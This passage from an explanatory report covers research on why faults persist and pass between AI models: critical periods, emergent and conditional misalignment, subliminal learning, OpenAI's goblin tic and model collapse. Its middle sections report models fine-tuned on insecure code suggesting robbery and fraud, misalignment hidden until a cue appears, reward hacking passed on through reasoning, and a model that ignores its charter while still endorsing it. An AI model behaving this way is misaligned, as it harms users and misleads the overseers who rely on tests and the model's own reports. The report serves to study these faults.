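Achille and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's answers depend on the exact values of its weights. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the probabilities that the network gives for its answers shift by an amount roughly proportional to

Fδ²

where F is the Fisher information of that weight. A weight with an F close to zero can change with almost no effect. The sum of F over all the weights is a rough measure of how much the network relies on its present connections.

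In a network trained on sharp pictures, this total rose steeply during the period of fast learning and then fell, although accuracy kept improving slightly. The harm from blurring the pictures for 40 epochs rose and fell at about the same times.

Individual layers changed too. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on its middle layers, which handle details of intermediate size. Blur destroyed those details, so a network trained on blurred pictures relied more on its upper layers. The network shifted some of its reliance back to the middle layers if the sharp pictures returned early enough, but if they returned late, the balance hardly changed however long training continued. This resembles generative entrenchment, since the upper layers depend on the output of the lower ones. The evidence is a correlation, though, and both the information and the sensitivity may follow the pace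 of learning.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse with equations because their layers only multiply inputs by weights and add the results. They gave a network two pathways, like two eyes, and temporarily blocked one.

In the simplest version of their equations, every layer in a pathway has the same strength w, which grows at a rate proportional to

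w^(D−1) × (S − K)

Here D is the number of layers, S is the strength of the feature the network must learn, and K is how much of it the two pathways have learned together, so S − K is the remaining error. Once the open pathway has learned the whole feature, the error is zero, and the blocked pathway has nothing to learn from even after it reopens.

The effect is stronger in deeper networks because the first term magnifies a head start. If w is 1.2 in the open pathway and 1.0 in the blocked one, the open pathway's layers grow 1.2 times as fast as the blocked pathway's in a two-layer network, but about five times as fast in a ten-layer one.

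The simulations were consistent with this. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 15 epochs, the other learned more of the feature, especially in deeper networks. The same block at epoch 100 had a negligible effect. In another test, they blocked one pathway early and permanently removed one feature from the other. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature. It could evidently still learn, but the open pathway had already learned the other features, so only one error remained to correct.

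The two pathways together still gave the right output, so an uneven split between them is not necessarily a fault. Early learning does more harm when the features it produces are only just good enough for a later task. Kleinman and colleagues also trained linear networks to fill in missing entries in a table of numbers. Pretraining on one table could reduce performance on another if brittle features learned from the first fit the second table's known entries well enough, because little error then remained for the network to learn better features from.

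### Repairing the damage with larger steps

The damage from blurred pictures may be less permanent than it first appeared. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and in the main experiment Achille and colleagues reduced it by 3 per cent after every epoch. It had therefore fallen to about 16 per cent of its original value when a network switched to sharp pictures after 60 epochs of blurred ones, and to 1.4 per cent after 140. These networks trained on as many sharp pictures as the undamaged one, but in much smaller steps.

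Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found the same loss of accuracy. When he reset the learning rate to its original value at the switch to sharp pictures, the network recovered almost all of that loss. Resetting to higher rates generally gave better recovery. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so gradually lowering the rate cannot be the whole explanation. But their constant rate was only 0.001, compared with a starting rate of 0.05 in the main experiment, and Pawlak's results suggest that a rate this low can also keep a network near its early solution.

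Critical periods are one example of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data as training continues. It can happen even if the early data contain no errors. Pawlak trained networks on 1,000 clean pictures, about 2 per cent of the full set, before giving them the rest. These networks ended up less accurate than networks trained on the full set from the start, and a long period on the small set did more harm than a long period on blurred pictures. Resetting the learning rate eliminated this drop in accuracy.

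The remedy may disturb things the network has learned correctly, because larger steps change the weights more. It was also less effective when Pawlak had spoiled the pictures in only some of the ten categories. Those networks often put pictures from the clean categories into the spoiled ones, though their overall accuracy could remain high. For example, if the error rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent in one of ten equally common categories and stays at 5 per cent in the others, the overall error rate rises only to 7 per cent.

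Pawlak tested one type of network on one collection of small images. His results are good evidence that a critical period need not be permanent, but they do not establish that the same reset would repair a large language model.

### Different end points

Even a tiny early change can affect where training ends. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, altered one, and trained both on the same pictures in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training led the two networks to different solutions. Small changes had much less effect after just 0.5 per cent of the training, and halfway through, only very large changes made a difference.

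To test whether the finished networks really differed, Kwok and colleagues mixed the networks' weights in various proportions and measured the error of each mixture. Suppose both networks have an error of 0.1, but a network with the average of their weights has an error of 1.5. The difference of 1.4 is a barrier, which indicates that training has led to two separate solutions. Two networks could in principle work identically with their internal units in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, but the barriers remained.

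Many combinations of weights can do the same task about equally well, so a different solution need not be worse. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar levels of performance. Combining the outputs of two networks often gave better results when the networks differed more, but not in one set of tests with a different type of image network. Chance can decide the outcome without making it clearly worse, as in Arthur's contest between two technologies.

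Every blurred picture pushes the network away from using fine detail, whereas a random change to one weight has no such consistent direction. *The Butterfly Effect* is therefore evidence that early events can have lasting effects but, unlike the blur experiment, it is not evidence that early faults persist.

Kwok and colleagues found that in some language tasks, the models with the longest pretraining were the most sensitive to small changes at the start of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. More pretraining therefore did not always make the outcome of fine-tuning more predictable.

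### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Language models are usually pretrained on far more text than developers later use to make them safe and helpful. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this imbalance tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, while a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so better prediction means better compression. If a model learns from a large set of pretraining text and a small set of safety examples, and then receives a little training on something else, the theory predicts that its compression of each set will worsen in inverse proportion to the set's size. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, compression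 of the safety examples worsens about 10,000 times as much. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. The result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they acknowledge needs testing.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training began with the best scores, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. A test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. In both experiments, the scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as a return to the pretrained state. The initial fall was faster in larger models, and in models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than 2 trillion.

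In a separate experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier version's answers, by 0.1 to 30 per cent.

The backward comparison is weaker evidence than its consistency suggests, because answers from the earlier versions may have been easier to predict. The experiment with unsafe examples is more convincing. Ji and colleagues found that a small amount of training on these examples could undo a larger amount of safety training, though the models did not revert on their own.

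Other researchers have reported a similar imbalance. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Maini et al. (2025) and Sam et al. (2025) both found that it is harder for post-training to remove behaviour learned in pretraining than the reverse.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly can change its behaviour much more widely. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when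 the examples presented the insecure code as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got similar results by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and fraud.

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that had become stronger was also very active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they are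 more likely to give such answers.

Reversing the effect took very little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers still counted as misaligned. They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would make 140. Either way, the model had earlier been trained on more than 40 examples of insecure code for each corrective one. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

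By the end of corrective training, the model trained on health advice had largely stopped giving malicious answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their results do not mean light fine-tuning can correct every kind of misalignment.

The quick reversal makes sense if the insecure code mainly strengthened patterns the model already had. Corrective training could then weaken those patterns without removing what the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four other models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

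*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests the influence of pretraining more directly in a small artificial system, where the researchers could control all the data. They varied how much of an unwanted behaviour the pretraining data contained, then trained every model on the wanted behaviour. When further training brought back the unwanted behaviour in one task, it spread further in models whose pretraining had contained more of it. The ratio of spread to direct effect rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. Training on the wanted behaviour had apparently suppressed some of the early learning without erasing it.

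### Faults that standard questions miss

A model can also pass the usual tests after corrective training but still misbehave in particular situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then answer the standard questions acceptably, but when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the original training, misaligned answers returned even after 10,000 corrective examples.

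Mixing good and bad examples in the same training set had a similar result. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3 per cent when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format.

In another test, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

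Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and found that the corrective methods often reduced misbehaviour even when the prompt contained a cue. Their results do not directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose most successful repair used secure code. Conversations rarely resemble programming tasks, so training on them does less to correct a model's behaviour in code-like situations. The remaining fault stays hidden until someone happens to include the cue in a prompt.

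Some behaviours that researchers have deliberately implanted in language models have also survived safety training.

### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including fictional ones that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose harmful actions. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

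The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. For example, an AI system might have to choose whether its successor would follow the developers' goals or its own. The researchers based some questions on articles and others on textbooks, and wrote the extra documents only for the situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

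| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the difference between 45 and 51 per cent is hard to interpret. The fall to 9 per cent is much stronger evidence, especially because there was a similar fall on the textbook questions.

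All four models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI survived. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also chose misaligned actions less often after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target.

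The difference between the models may have persisted partly because the post-training's safety examples mostly dealt with dangerous or offensive requests from users, while the test questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power by AI systems. Post-training that covered those situations might have left a smaller difference. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning, which is now common at the leading companies.

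The documents about well-behaved AI did not need to come early in training. When the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout and had read about ten times as many. These results show little sign of an early critical period, although *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that timing effects in language models might resemble critical periods in vision.

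### When a few examples outweigh millions of words

If text added late can change a model's behaviour, later training may be able to change it again. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented shipping business. The model had to choose one of five ships for each trading run. It first went through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which it read documents either about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules or about dispatchers who maximised profit.

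The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

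The charter documents contained 190 million tokens. Baines and colleagues give the size of the conflicting examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the charter documents were at least 2,000 times as long. When the researchers asked the models about the charter, the model that now mostly ignored the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as the other model did.

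The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model trained on text about maximising profit did so in 92 per cent of the test cases, and in 46 per cent after fine-tuning on data in which 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter. Choosing the cheapest ship may be easier to learn than applying seven clauses.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger dataset always has more influence. They suggest that the number of tokens is a poor guide to which dataset will have more influence when one describes a behaviour and the other gives direct practice in the task. They do not refute Ji and colleagues, whose theory mainly concerns the much larger volume of pretraining text. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use different methods from theirs.

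### What predicts whether a fault persists

An early fault is harder to remove if much of the network depends on it. Blurred images affected the details that several layers were learning to use, and their effects were harder to reverse than those of shuffled labels, which mainly affected the last layer. The insecure code in the GPT-4o experiments came at the end of training, so little later learning could depend on it. As in other engineered systems, how much depends on a fault is a better guide to how hard it is to remove than how old it is. This is partly an inference, because these experiments did not measure dependence in the same way for images and language.

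The amount of corrective training also matters, but only if the examples trigger the fault. In the shipping experiment, 164 relevant examples changed most of the model's choices, while 10,000 ordinary conversations did not fully correct the models trained on insecure code. Training in one area may not carry over to another. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on five of the charter's seven rules, it learned those five completely. It followed the other two, which it had only read about, 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not read the charter.

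If a fault does not lower the training score, further training may well leave it in place. The 8,192 original shipping examples rewarded both motives equally, which is probably why the one learned from the documents survived. Similarly, the blocked pathway in the linear network could not learn a feature once the other pathway had removed the error. A fault confined to a few categories, or to questions about fishing, may barely affect the average score that developers see.

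Later training can still weaken a behaviour that developers want to keep, even when the score does not penalise it. Baines and colleagues repeated the shipping test on another model, replacing the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. The charter documents had raised charter-following by 34 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but raised it by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Asking the model about its rules may not reveal such a loss, so developers need to test what it does after each training stage, including in situations that resemble its earlier training.

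## How faults pass from one AI model to the next

A fault in one AI model can pass to the next even when the developer pretrains the new model from random weights, because much of what shapes those weights comes from earlier models. The developer may use an older model's answers as training examples. It may also reuse the reward signals that score answers during reinforcement learning and the filters that select the training text. It usually keeps most of its written rules for the model's behaviour and most of the architecture, which is the layout of the network's layers. Some new versions start from an existing model's pretrained weights instead.

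Reusing parts from an earlier AI model saves work, and people have already tested those parts. But a reward signal that scores long-winded answers too highly will do the same when it is used to train the next model, unless someone notices.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. An answer quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) called ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI did not find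 the numbers alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and a second investigation found the first clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If the model had just picked up a fashion from the internet, the word should have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

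OpenAI then used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward signal, which was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Suppose mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per 1,000 Nerdy answers and from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 other answers. The increase would be obvious in the Nerdy answers and easy to miss in the others, although most users would receive the others.

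OpenAI attributes the tic to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

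GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause of the habit. The case is good evidence that the habit reached a new model but weaker evidence of how it got there, because OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself. All the figures come from OpenAI.

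Three of OpenAI's four measures removed something, and the other was a workaround:

- In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers, because the instructions that most often produced them had gone, but this did not change the model's weights.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, which was the original cause.
- It filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, so that later models would not learn the habit from old answers.
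- For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to the text that the model receives before each conversation. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

The habit of mentioning goblins remained in GPT-5.5's weights despite the instruction. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin mentions back.

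OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether the removals worked in later models.

Timing made the fault harder to remove. About four months passed between the first clear sighting of it and the end of the Nerdy personality. A company that needs four months to trace a fault and starts training a new model every two months will start training two more models before it knows what to change.

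### Traits in unrelated data

Some traits can pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and named subliminal learning. Such traits are harder to find than a word like "goblin", which anyone can search for in the data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

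Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. For example, suppose a simplified model has two weights, and both the numbers it writes and its tendency to say "cat" depend on their sum. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises the sum, which slightly changes its numbers. A student with the same layout can match those numbers only by raising its own sum, so it also says "cat" more often. But if another student's numbers depend on the difference between its weights, it can match the teacher's numbers without changing its sum, so it doesn't become more likely to say "cat".

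*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) illustrates the effect with an image classifier that has two sets of outputs sharing the same lower layers. Researchers train a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits using the first set. They leave the second set out of the training, so it changes only because the shared layers change. A student network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the second set of outputs on images of random noise. The student gets better at recognising digits even though it never sees a digit or a label.

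In language models, a few positions in the text seem to carry most of the signal. Schrodi and colleagues looked for places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving those rare tokens out of the student's training mostly removed the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because two networks that start differently are unlikely to link the same numbers to the same preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose training history they knew. They compared the student with models trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted a run as clear transfer if the student gave the target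 animal a higher probability than any of those models did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

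Traits can evidently pass between different models, but in this test they passed far more strongly between copies of the same model. A new version built on old pretrained weights therefore seems more likely to inherit traits than one pretrained from scratch. But in a second family of models, traits passed no more strongly between models that shared only their starting weights than between models that shared only their pretraining text.

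Sharing a starting model also mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In this method, a form of distillation, the student writes a passage and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage. This result may be the more relevant one because developers increasingly use such methods in post-training.

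Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one test, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent when the researchers asked their questions with the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it was only 12.9 per cent. The effect weakened when the set of additional weights was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the original weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a small model, so it can occur without LoRA. But most of these experiments concern a preference for an animal, and they do not show that a serious fault would spread as easily.

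### What filters miss

A filter that reads one example at a time may miss a fault passed on through training data. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. The new lists kept only these frequencies from the teacher, yet they produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. Each list would look normal on its own, and only a count across thousands of them could reveal a difference.

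In earlier research on larger models, by contrast, shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's answers removed most of the effect, which suggests that the order of the numbers also matters in those models. Shuffling would not fix ordinary training data, though, because it would also destroy the meaning of the text.

A model's written reasoning can also pass on a tendency to cheat. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers told a model to look for such tricks, then kept only the answers in which it had not used one, along with the reasoning that led to them. That reasoning still included passages in which the model considered cheating, and a second model trained on this material became more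 likely to cheat.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the traits a student model acquired depended on both the model and the instructions used to generate its training data. Developers who check only what the examples explicitly show could miss this. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning, where the effect may differ.

### Model collapse

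Models also inherit from one another by accident, because people publish AI-generated text that ends up in pretraining data. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. That figure is a projection and includes pages where AI changed only part of the text.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a kind of sentence makes up a fraction q of a model's output, and the next model trains on M sentences, the chance that the training set contains none of that kind is

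(1 − q)^M

A training set of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing something that appears, on average, once in 1,000 sentences. With 10,000 sentences, the chance falls to about 0.005 per cent. If the training set misses it, later models have nothing to learn it from. Larger datasets protect all but the rarest material from this sampling error, but a model can also misjudge how common things are, and the next model then learns from the mistake.

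Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

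The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), later reported a similar result. The researchers point out that new web text usually adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors increased from one model to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, errors stayed level or fell.

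They also worked out the squared error for simple linear models. The table shows each error as a multiple of the error of a model trained on the original data.

| Model in the series | Latest output only | Latest output only, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

If each model trains only on the previous model's output, each adds 1 to the squared error. If the amount of output also grows with each model, the tenth has ten times as much data as the first and adds a tenth. If the tenth model also trains on all the earlier data, the newest output makes up only a tenth of the total, and the squared error rises by a hundredth. The increases then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*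 (2024) also supports the conclusion that keeping all the data stops the error from growing without limit.

Keeping the original data does not prevent every loss. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when all the data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that models trained on a mixture of real and generated data do worse than models trained on an equal amount of purely real data, unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because an error can level off and still be 64 per cent higher than it was at the start.

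Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, from any rise in error to a total loss of variety. They conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic forms with ordinary practices, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the study of accumulating data, so the review is not fully independent, but it agrees with what Shumailov and colleagues found when they kept a tenth of the original text.

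Keeping the old text preserves things that later models might forget, but it would not have stopped the goblins, which came from a reward and from examples that developers had chosen to reuse.

### Rules, users and expectations

People can also carry a behaviour forward through the documents developers publish on how their models should behave. OpenAI intends its document to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change. Forethought argues that four kinds of inertia may nevertheless make such rules last, so very capable future models could end up following rules written for much weaker ones.

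Through direct inertia, a fault can pass to a new model without anyone deciding to keep it, because new models learn from older models' answers and from what people write online about ChatGPT or Claude. Forethought thinks developers can overcome this fairly easily when a behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, because they can write training examples against it. Broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. Forethought also says that post-training may weaken the influence of online descriptions.

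Institutional inertia comes from within the company. Lawyers, engineers and managers have agreed on the existing rules, and the people who wrote them may be attached to them. The company may also have built its training methods around them. Billions of conversations have exposed many of the existing rules' weaknesses, whereas new rules could fail in ways nobody has seen, so small amendments are safer than a fresh start. Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems rapidly design better successors and busy managers keep the old rules by default. It acknowledges that people dispute how likely such a period is, and that AI might help rewrite the rules.

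Users and developers can make a model's behavior hard to change, much as typists' training made QWERTY hard to replace. Users get used to how a model behaves, and other companies write software that relies on it to refuse certain requests. If a new model stopped refusing them, those companies might have to add their own safeguards. This inertia affects only existing uses, and Forethought notes that the most important uses of AI may not have begun.

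Forethought's example of users' attachment is GPT-4o, which OpenAI found hard to withdraw because people were attached to its hard-to-define mannerisms. The case supports the claim that changing a model's character has a downside, even when a newer model is available. It does not show that the newer models kept those mannerisms. Users may also have been defending qualities that were not faults, and Forethought does not say how many of them objected.

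Norm-setting inertia depends on what the public expects. If people expect chatbots not to favour the company that made them or the government in power, a developer that broke this norm would face protests and might lose customers. Forethought expects this pressure to protect good behaviour more than bad, but is unsure how strong it is.

The essay argues from plausible mechanisms and doesn't count how many rules have lasted or how many developers have changed. It is most convincing on institutions and users, where other industries have long shown the same pattern.

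### Tokenisers and chips

New models can inherit faults through design choices, such as how they represent text. Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens and gives each one a number. A common word may be a single token, which contains no direct record of its letters. The model then has to learn spelling indirectly, which can make it hard to count the letters in a word.

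A developer cannot simply swap the tokeniser of a finished model, because the weights that handle each token would no longer match the text. Suppose a small model has 160 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, each with 768 weights at the input and another 768 at the output. About 77 million weights, almost half the total, belong to particular tokens. The share is usually much lower in large models, but the other layers have also learned to work with the same tokens.

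Training a new model from scratch removes that obstacle, but a company may still have a reason to keep the old tokeniser. A student model can copy a teacher model's probabilities directly only where both use the same tokens. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they had to limit the comparison to tokens that both tokenisers had. Keeping the tokeniser therefore helps a company that wants its new model to learn from its old one, much as matching a neighbour's gauge helped a railway.

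Chips may also help keep the transformer architecture in place. Most language models are transformers, which spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics chips do this quickly. Chip makers have good reason to improve the operations their customers use most, and each improvement makes transformers more attractive for the next model. A different design might need more software engineering, or even new chips, before anyone could compare it fairly. This meets David's conditions for lock-in, but it is not evidence that transformers are inferior. As with light-water reactors, nobody knows how well the neglected designs would perform after the same investment.

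### How much retraining can undo

A developer has advantages that railway companies lacked. It owns the whole model, can change every copy at once, and can sometimes reverse a behaviour with little further training, as OpenAI's researchers did with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Most inherited faults should therefore be easier to correct than a track gauge, provided someone notices them.

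The conditions for correcting the goblin fault were close to ideal. It showed up as a word anyone could search for, users reported it, and a single company controlled the rewards and the data. The fault still passed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. An inherited tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes would have no such word to search for, and it might also please the people who score the answers. Such a fault would probably take longer to trace, although one case cannot show how much longer.

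A developer could make a change easier before anyone needs it by writing alternative rules, preparing training examples and tests for them, and trying them on a small internal model. It could also take more care when a model gains a new ability, before habits form around it. For example, models now seldom negotiate with strangers on a user's behalf, and they behave inconsistently when they do. A model running a vending machine might give generous discounts to anyone who asks nicely, or it might drive a very hard bargain. Developers can still choose how honest such a model should be without breaking anyone's software or disappointing anyone's expectations.

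## Which known faults of AI models have shrunk

Arnold Barnett had fifty years of figures for one measure, deaths per boarding, so he could show that flying had become safer. Few faults of AI models have such a record. The best-documented measure is a model's average error in predicting text, which falls steadily as models grow but is a poor guide to any particular fault.

### Average error

Developers usually measure this error as the loss. At each point in a text, software takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next and computes its negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69, and 10 per cent gives 2.3. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text.

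In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

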